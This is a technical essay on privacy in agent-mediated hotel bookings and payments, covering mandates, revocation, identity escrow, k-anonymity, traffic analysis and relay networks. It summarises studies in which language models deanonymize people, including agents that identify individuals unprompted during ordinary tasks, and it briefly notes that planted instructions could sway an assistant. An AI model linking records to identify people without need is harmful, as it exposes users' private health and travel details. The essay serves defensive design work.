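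Outside A, wallets, card networks and payment processors "MAY" reject overlapping mandates, but the standard doesn't require them to. Suppose the assistant books a $430 room at each of three hotels under one $600 mandate. Every payment passes the amount check, but the total is $1,290. A wallet that keeps a record of the mandate can stop the second payment. If the mandate permits cards from two wallets, each might approve one payment with no record of the other. The hotels can't catch the overspending either, because none of them sees the other bookings. The FIDO Alliance's working groups, which now develop the standard, could close much of this gap by requiring the overlap check and specifying who keeps the total.

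If C accepts the booking but its receipt never arrives, the assistant has no rejection and must wait, and D's last room may sell in the meantime. If the assistant tries D anyway, the patient may end up with two rooms. Zhou and Zhang warn about this kind of repeated operation when the first outcome is unknown. With an expiry time, the assistant knows when C can no longer accept the mandate, but it still needs a way to ask C or the wallet whether C has already accepted it.

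### Withdrawing a grant

If the doctor postpones her treatment, the patient may want to cancel the grant before anyone books a room. Her phone can tell A that it's cancelled, but B already has a copy, and she doesn't know which hotels B has contacted. A bank can publish its cancelled credentials at an address every hotel knows, but Oliver acknowledges that an individual can't easily do the same.

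He suggests short lifetimes and tight restrictions on use. The open mandate in AP2's example lasts one hour, so an agent that doesn't receive a cancellation can misuse the mandate only until the hour ends. An hour may be long enough to book a room, but not to wait three weeks for the price to fall. For longer tasks, the phone could sign a new one-day grant each morning. The patient would risk at most a day of misuse, but her agents would have to stop if her phone was off when a new grant was due.

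A status list allows longer grants. The issuer publishes a string of bits, one for each credential, and changes a bit from 0 to 1 to revoke that credential. C downloads the whole list and checks the position written in the patient's credential, so the issuer can't tell whose credential C is checking. The web standard for such lists requires at least 131,072 positions, which take up only 16 kilobytes before compression.

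If C asked the issuer about just one credential, the issuer would learn that this customer was dealing with this hotel at this moment. Even with a full list, a status check can reveal information in other ways:

- The position is an identifier. If the patient shows the same one at two hotels, they can match their records, so every single-use credential needs its own position.
- C can keep checking after her stay and see when she cancels the credential.
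- If her phone published its own list, the list's address would identify her, and whoever hosted it would see each download.

Her phone should therefore use a large list that A or her bank runs for many customers.

C must also decide how old a list it will accept. With an hourly download, a cancelled grant may keep working for up to an hour. Blackburn and colleagues accept a recent copy for low-risk transactions and ask for a live check when the risk is higher. This is sensible for security, but the status service then learns most about large or unusual purchases. A zero-knowledge proof could show that a hidden position isn't on the latest list of cancelled credentials. The issuer would learn nothing about the booking, but the agent would need the latest list and more computing time.

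Cancelling the first grant must also stop the agents further down the chain. Zhou and Zhang note that a delegated agent can keep working after the agent above it has changed its plan. They describe VERA, a system that revokes individual links in a delegation graph and lets a shared agent continue as long as another independent authorization is valid. So if the patient's employer had also hired B, her cancellation wouldn't stop B's work for the employer. *AAP* (2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF, is meant to pass revocations between organizations within a fixed time.

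Replacing a mandate, the document that records a user's permission for an agent to spend, can reset the agent's budget. Dakota, a payments company, used to count spending separately for each mandate, so a customer who cancelled one and created another to change the limit unknowingly gave the agent a fresh budget. Dakota now keeps the total when a customer amends a mandate. If an agent has spent $9,000 of a $10,000 monthly limit and the customer raises the limit to $20,000, the agent has $11,000 left. Systems should therefore keep a single spending total for each permission, even if the mandate is replaced.

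### Evidence for a dispute

Suppose C charges the patient for a more expensive room than the one she approved. Under AP2, either A or C can supply the checkout mandate and its receipt. A, the wallet, the card network or the payment processor can supply the payment mandate and its receipt. Whoever investigates then checks that:

1. The checkout mandate is valid, and its hash matches C's signed checkout document.
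2. The checkout receipt contains the hash of that mandate.
3. The payment mandate is valid and refers to the same checkout.
4. The payment receipt contains the hash of the payment mandate.

If all four checks succeed, the documents show what each party approved, and none of the checks requires the patient's name. The wallet already has her identity and can arrange a refund. The documents can't show whether she understood the screen or whether a planted instruction influenced the assistant's choice. PYMNTS expects disputes to require a more detailed record of what the consumer told the agent. That record could reveal the clinic, so A should not share her conversation unless the dispute depends on it.

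AP2 doesn't specify how long companies must keep the documents or how a user can retrieve them. Massar's *Agentic Protocol Fragility* criticized version 0.1 because a customer who changed phones couldn't retrieve the original mandate for a return. According to AP2, a future version could let companies use the transaction identifier to request a checkout mandate automatically. This would help with returns, but a payment company could also use it to learn which room the patient booked. The request should require evidence of a dispute as well as the identifier.

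An outside auditor has the same difficulty. Dogru (2026) points out in *Cedulon*, a company's draft proposal, that mandate protocols don't by themselves give outsiders a record they can retrieve. Cedulon would add one, along with signed receipts for spending. An auditor who checks totals needs the amounts and signatures, but seldom needs to know which hotel or guest was involved.

### Identity escrow

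Sometimes a seller really does need to find the user. A guest may wreck her room and refuse to pay, for example. Identity escrow leaves her name with someone who may reveal it only under agreed conditions. A could simply keep a private record of which customer made each booking. With encryption, C can hold the name itself without being able to read it:

1. The patient's phone encrypts her name with the escrow agent's public key. It ties the encrypted name to one booking, one kind of claim and an end date.
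2. The phone proves in zero knowledge that this is the name her bank certified. Otherwise she could encrypt a false one.
3. C checks the proof and stores the encrypted name.
4. If there is serious damage, C sends it to the escrow agent with the signed booking, photographs and a repair bill.
5. The escrow agent checks the evidence and the conditions before it decrypts the name.

A, the bank, a consumer organization or a court could hold the key that reveals users' names. A already knows who the patient is, but it may want to please the hotels it works with. Splitting the key among three organizations, so that any two must cooperate to use it, prevents a single dishonest employee from reading every name. It offers less protection from governments if the same court has authority over all three.

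A hotel might also exaggerate damage to identify a guest who wrote a bad review. A thief who obtained the whole key could decrypt every stored name without anyone noticing. The escrow agent should therefore tell the user about each request, before revealing the name where possible, publish how many names it reveals, and destroy old keys when the period for claims ends. The evidence should also identify the party at fault. If B made the duplicate bookings, C needs to find B, and revealing the patient's name would expose her without helping C do that.

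British car number plates show how easily disclosure meant to be exceptional can become routine. A plate doesn't show the name of the car's keeper, but the licensing agency may give it to anyone with "reasonable cause". Private parking companies request keepers' names millions of times a year, and many of these requests may be justified. An escrow agent for hotel bookings would face similar pressure to make disclosure routine if it earned a fee from every request.

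### Identifying everyone, or only after a dispute

A hotel that collects names from the start can identify a guest without persuading an escrow agent to help. It can refuse a guest who caused trouble last year, and guests may behave better if they know the hotel can find them. It can also notice repeated cancellations, even when no single one would justify revealing a name. The IETF draft on anonymous bots acknowledges that its approach doesn't support lists of banned users or audits of what a bot has done.

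Routinely identifying customers exposes all of them to find the few involved in disputes. If one booking in 500 led to a serious dispute, a hotel would collect 499 names it never needed for that purpose, and a breach would expose them all. Having the names would also encourage the hotel to use them for other purposes. Withholding names until there is a dispute avoids most of this, provided the hotel can limit its losses in the meantime.

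A hotel can often protect itself without learning a patient's name. A $200 deposit held by her wallet covers minor damage, and a credential that can be used three times limits how many refundable rooms she can hold at once. To keep out a banned guest, the hotel can use a pairwise pseudonym or ask for a zero-knowledge proof that the new request doesn't come from anyone on its list of past offenders. Such proofs have existed since 2007, although the early designs got slower as the list grew.

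For price requests and cancellable reservations, identifying the user only after a dispute is the better rule, because the possible loss is small and most of the people asking will never become guests. The choice of rule matters less once the patient arrives, since she then has to give the hotel her name anyway. Routine identification is easier to defend when a mistake can't be undone with money, as when an agent asks to collect someone's medicine or change their medical record.

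## Identification through request details and traffic patterns

A zero-knowledge proof can convince company C that a customer approved a booking without revealing anything about her, but C still has to read the booking request. For example, the request might be for a step-free room near the cancer clinic for three nights from May 12. Many people visit the city that week, some need a step-free room, and a few are going to the clinic, but perhaps only the customer fits all three descriptions.

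*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) cites two well-known examples of how few details can identify a person. Zip code, birth date and gender singled out 87% of the US population, and four locations with times singled out 95% of the people in a set of mobile phone records. A hotel stay also places a person at a known location and time, so a company that has the patient's location history might recognize her after a few trips.

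Rare details, like rare purpose labels, narrow the search for a person fastest. Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) explain in *RAT-Bench* that living in Rhode Island identifies a person more than living in California does, and that a 30-year-old female chief executive is easier to find than a 50-year-old male one. A budget of $600 is common, but one of $587 could be enough to match two requests.

### Counting the people who fit

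The usual measure of this risk is k-anonymity. A set of records is k-anonymous if every combination of identifying details in it fits at least k people. The smallest group determines the result:

k = min(n₁, n₂, …, nₘ)

Here n₁ to nₘ are the numbers of people who share each combination. Suppose B's log contains six requests from six customers, without their names:

| Customer | Exact request | Coarser version |
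|---|---|---|
| The patient | May 12, 3 nights, Clinic Street, step-free | May 10–16, 1–3 nights, city center, step-free |
| Second | May 13, 2 nights, Clinic Street, step-free | May 10–16, 1–3 nights, city center, step-free |
| Third | May 15, 3 nights, Station Road, step-free | May 10–16, 1–3 nights, city center, step-free |
| Fourth | May 12, 1 night, Harbor Road, standard | May 10–16, 1–3 nights, city center, standard |
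| Fifth | May 14, 2 nights, Harbor Road, standard | May 10–16, 1–3 nights, city center, standard |
| Sixth | May 16, 1 night, Station Road, standard | May 10–16, 1–3 nights, city center, standard |

Every exact request is different, so k is 1, and anyone who knows when the patient travelled can find her entry. The coarser version has two groups of three, so k is 3. The UK's standard for health data requires k to be at least 5, according to Krčo and colleagues. B could meet that standard by also deleting the type of room, which would put all six customers in one group.

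This works for a log that B keeps after the trip, but C can't reserve a room for "1–3 nights" in an unspecified part of the week. B can still be vague at first by asking each hotel for its prices for the whole week and comparing the dates itself, so that only C learns which nights the patient needs.

A high k doesn't always protect her. If all three customers who want step-free rooms are cancer patients, a reader learns that she has cancer without knowing which entry is hers. Repeated trips also shrink the group she could belong to. Suppose 200 of the city's 20,000 regular visitors stay near the clinic on any given night, and C can link the patient's requests through a reused key or session identifier. If the others choose their dates independently, about two of those there on her first visit will also be there on her second, and probably none will be there for all three of her first visits.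 A company with a list of who was in the city on those nights could then name her.

An assistant could estimate k before it sends anything. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) describes such an estimate for requests that a user's own system passes to an outside language model. It converts k to a score:

score = log₂(k) / log₂(400 million)

A request that fits only one person scores 0, one that fits 1,000 people scores about 0.35, and one that fits 100,000 scores about 0.58. Without the logarithms, both of the larger groups would score almost 0 because they are tiny fractions of the population. In a test, requests with more personal details tended to have a lower estimated k, the number of people a request fits, with a correlation of −0.40. This basic check shows only that the estimate tends to move in the right direction, not that a request with an estimated k of 1,000 fits 1,000 people.

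### What language models can work out

Matching scattered details to a person used to take an expert or a patient investigator. Language models can now do much of this work for a few dollars or less.

*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) repeated a famous attack on film ratings that Netflix had published without names. This is the test most like a hotel searching its own guest records. The researchers gave AI agents the rating histories of 1,000 anonymous users and two ratings by one of them, with the dates shifted by up to 21 days and some ratings changed by a star. GPT-5 found the right user in 79.2% of cases and Claude 4.5 in 53.3%, compared with 56.0% to 60.2% for the original hand-built method. With eight ratings, GPT-5 was right 99% of the time. Like a rating, a past booking combines a choice with a date, so C may need only a few bookings to recognize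 a guest.

An agent may also identify someone without being asked. Ko and colleagues gave models two tables of ten people each, with one person in both, and asked an ordinary business question that required comparing the tables. Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 70% to 80% of cases, depending on the type of data, and GPT-5 in 0% to 25%. A privacy instruction reduced Claude's average identification rate from 77% to 7%, while its score on the business task fell only from 0.97 to 0.92. C should therefore give its agents such an instruction, even if it doesn't want to identify its anonymous guests.

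Other researchers have tested whether models can find a name on the open web:

- Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after redacting some details. Of the 24 interviews that mentioned published work, Li matched six to specific publications. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50.
- Lermen and colleagues removed names and links from the profiles of 338 users of the forum Hacker News. Their agent identified 226 of them, or 67%, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each profile cost $1 to $4.
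- Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, generated 822 interviews from public information about real people. The best models identified 47% to 48% of the people. Three models identified 15% to 28% without any web search, from what they had learned in training.

Deleting names and places often failed to prevent identification. Wen and Li used standard masking software on 143 interviews whose subjects at least one model had already identified. At least one model still identified the subject in 85.3% of them, because the text retained details such as a job description together with a project and a time span. Replacing true details with false ones reduced the models' average accuracy from 75.1% to 34.2%, but some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. This defense is of little use to the patient because a false arrival date would get her the wrong room.

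An anonymous request can also be linked to earlier ones by its content alone. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested services that hide who sent a prompt but pass on its text. By comparing the text with users' past conversations, an attacker could recognize at least one anonymous conversation for about 50% to 75% of users in a collection of programming chats, but for at most about 10% in a collection of general chats. The attacker wrongly treated 10% of the people who weren't in its records as if they were. A vouching intermediary that removes the patient's name but forwards her own words leaves her open to the same matching.

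These figures probably overstate how likely someone is to name the patient from one hotel request. The Hacker News users had linked their own LinkedIn profiles, and the people in Wen and Li's interviews had described themselves publicly on Reddit, so both groups were easier to find than most people. The texts were also much longer than a booking. When Ko and colleagues masked 30 privacy-relevant ChatGPT conversations, their agent could name only one person, who belonged to a group of at most 12 possible users. The patient may have written nothing online about her treatment. A company that already has her past bookings is a more realistic threat because it can recognize her without using the web.

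### Recognizing a task from encrypted traffic

Outsiders can learn about the trip even if they can't read the request. A network operator can see which agents contact each other and when, as well as the direction and size of each encrypted message. A few companies are well placed to watch this traffic. Dangol found 1,424 remotely reachable agent endpoints in the public MCP registry, and 75% of them were behind Cloudflare, Amazon or Google.

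To test how much such an observer could infer, Dangol simulated eight types of A2A workflow and anchored the simulation to a capture of real traffic. Each type called on agents with different abilities, in a different order, and many abilities appeared in several types. Guessing the type would be right 12.5% of the time. A classifier trained on labeled examples was right 99% of the time without access to any content, and 70% of the time after seeing only the first tenth of a workflow.

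Dangol then tried several defenses:

- **Fresh identifiers:** agents use a new network identifier for each interaction. This wasn't enough on its own, because message sizes and times still gave the task away.
- **Padding and batching:** agents fill every message to the same size and send messages at regular intervals. This wasn't enough on its own either, because the observer could still recognize the agents involved.
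- **Both together:** accuracy fell to 42%. The number and order of the messages still revealed something.
- **Hidden directory lookups:** agents often find each other through a directory, which can read what kind of agent a caller wants. Without protection, the directory could identify every task. Hiding the lookups reduced its accuracy to chance but did nothing about the network observer.

These percentages come from a simulation with cleaner timing than real networks have. They measure how often the observer recognized the type of task, not how often it learned the user's name. For the patient, the type would be something like "medical trip". If her assistant runs on her phone, the observer may be able to connect the task type to her home internet address. If it runs on A's servers, the observer sees an address that many of A's customers share.

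Dangol also recorded 270 workflows of nine types between working A2A agents. Accuracy was lower there, at 67%, but still six times the 11% expected by chance. Fresh identifiers alone made almost no difference, padding and batching alone reduced accuracy to about four times chance, and both together reduced it to chance. Even without defenses, accuracy dropped to 18%, not far above chance, when the workflow used a combination of agents that the classifier had never seen. The observer was therefore recognizing routines rather than working out what an unfamiliar task was for. If B arranged every clinic trip by contacting a hotel, a medical taxi and a pharmacy in that order, an observer could learn the pattern, but would find it much harder to recognize a trip that B put together differently.

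Ordinary cloud services share this weakness, and the same method recognized traffic between them even more accurately. Agents' traffic differs mainly in that it passes between companies, so more outsiders can watch it.

### Where A2A expects a lasting identity

Dangol examined the three places in A2A where the assumption that an agent has a stable identifier conflicts with using fresh ones.

The first identifying detail is the callback address. A hotel agent may need hours to confirm a room, so A2A lets the caller supply a web address where the hotel can send updates. If B gives the same address every time, C can link B's requests. If B creates a separate address for each customer, C can link that customer's trips. B can avoid this by polling C for updates at intervals, which A2A permits, or by collecting them from a temporary queue. B loses some speed but no essential function.

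The privacy leak during discovery is easier to fix. An agent normally downloads another agent's Agent Card from a known address. The download reveals the caller's interest before it has sent a request, which is a problem if the card belongs to a service for cancer patients. If the caller downloads the card through a relay, a network observer no longer sees it connect to the card's address, and the card doesn't have to change.

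Authentication has no such workaround. A2A agents commonly authenticate with a certificate or a login tied to a permanent identity, which makes their requests linkable. To avoid this, the companies would have to replace these credentials with tokens that prove only what the caller may do, such as the blind-signed tokens of Privacy Pass. C would then have to accept bookings without knowing which travel agent sent them, and many hotels would want a deposit or a guarantee first.

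Hiding the agent's identity doesn't always benefit the user, because B's name reveals little about any one traveler if B serves a million of them. But if the patient runs her own agent, its certificate identifies her as well as a customer number would.

### Relays, onion routing and mix networks

Oblivious HTTP, an internet standard, is one of three kinds of transport that can hide who is contacting whom. It sends each request through two companies. The first knows the sender but can't read the request, and the second can read the request but doesn't know the sender. This protects the sender only as long as the two companies don't cooperate.

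Onion routing, which Tor uses, wraps a message in several layers of encryption. Each relay removes one layer and has only the addresses of the machines immediately before and after it on the route. Tor forwards messages quickly, so someone who watches both ends of the route can match the messages entering and leaving by their timing. A mix network such as Nym makes this harder by delaying messages, changing their order and adding dummy traffic.

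Dangol tested several of these options with real A2A software and six types of task, so random guessing would identify the task type correctly 16.7% of the time. The accuracy figures below are for setups that also use fresh identifiers or, in the case of Oblivious HTTP, its own separation of sender and request.

| Transport | What it hides | What still shows | Observer's accuracy | Time per workflow |
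|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary encrypted web connection | Content | Addresses, times, sizes and number of messages | 92% | 0.26 s |
| Oblivious HTTP | The sender's address from the recipient | Times, sizes and number of messages | 65% | Low by design; no comparable figure |
| Tor | The sender's location and the full route | Times, sizes and number of messages | 65% | 5.89 s |
| Nym | Who contacts whom, and much of the timing inside the network | Sizes and number of messages at the edge | 73% | 8.26 s |
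| Padding and regular timing, without an anonymity network | Sizes and times | Number and order of messages | 32% | 1.62 s |

Nym did poorly because Dangol's observer watched messages at the edge, where they enter or leave the application, and not inside the mix network that Nym protects. Nym should do much better against a network operator in the middle. But C, or a company that handles C's incoming traffic, sits at the edge, so agents that use Nym or Tor still need padding.

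An eight-second delay hardly matters for a room that the patient needs next month, but it matters more when B exchanges many messages with ten hotels. Hiding the number of messages adds the most overhead, because agents must send a constant stream of real and dummy data. In Dangol's comparison of defenses, this multiplied the amount of data by 16, and it brought accuracy down to chance only when combined with fresh identifiers. For most bookings, padding and fresh identifiers seem like a more reasonable compromise.

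The benefit also depends on how many companies use fresh identifiers and padding. When half of them did, the observer still recognized 91% of tasks, and when a quarter did, accuracy didn't fall at all, because partly protected traffic forms a recognizable pattern. For the same reason, A should protect every trip it books in the same way, since padding only the medical ones would reveal which trips were medical.
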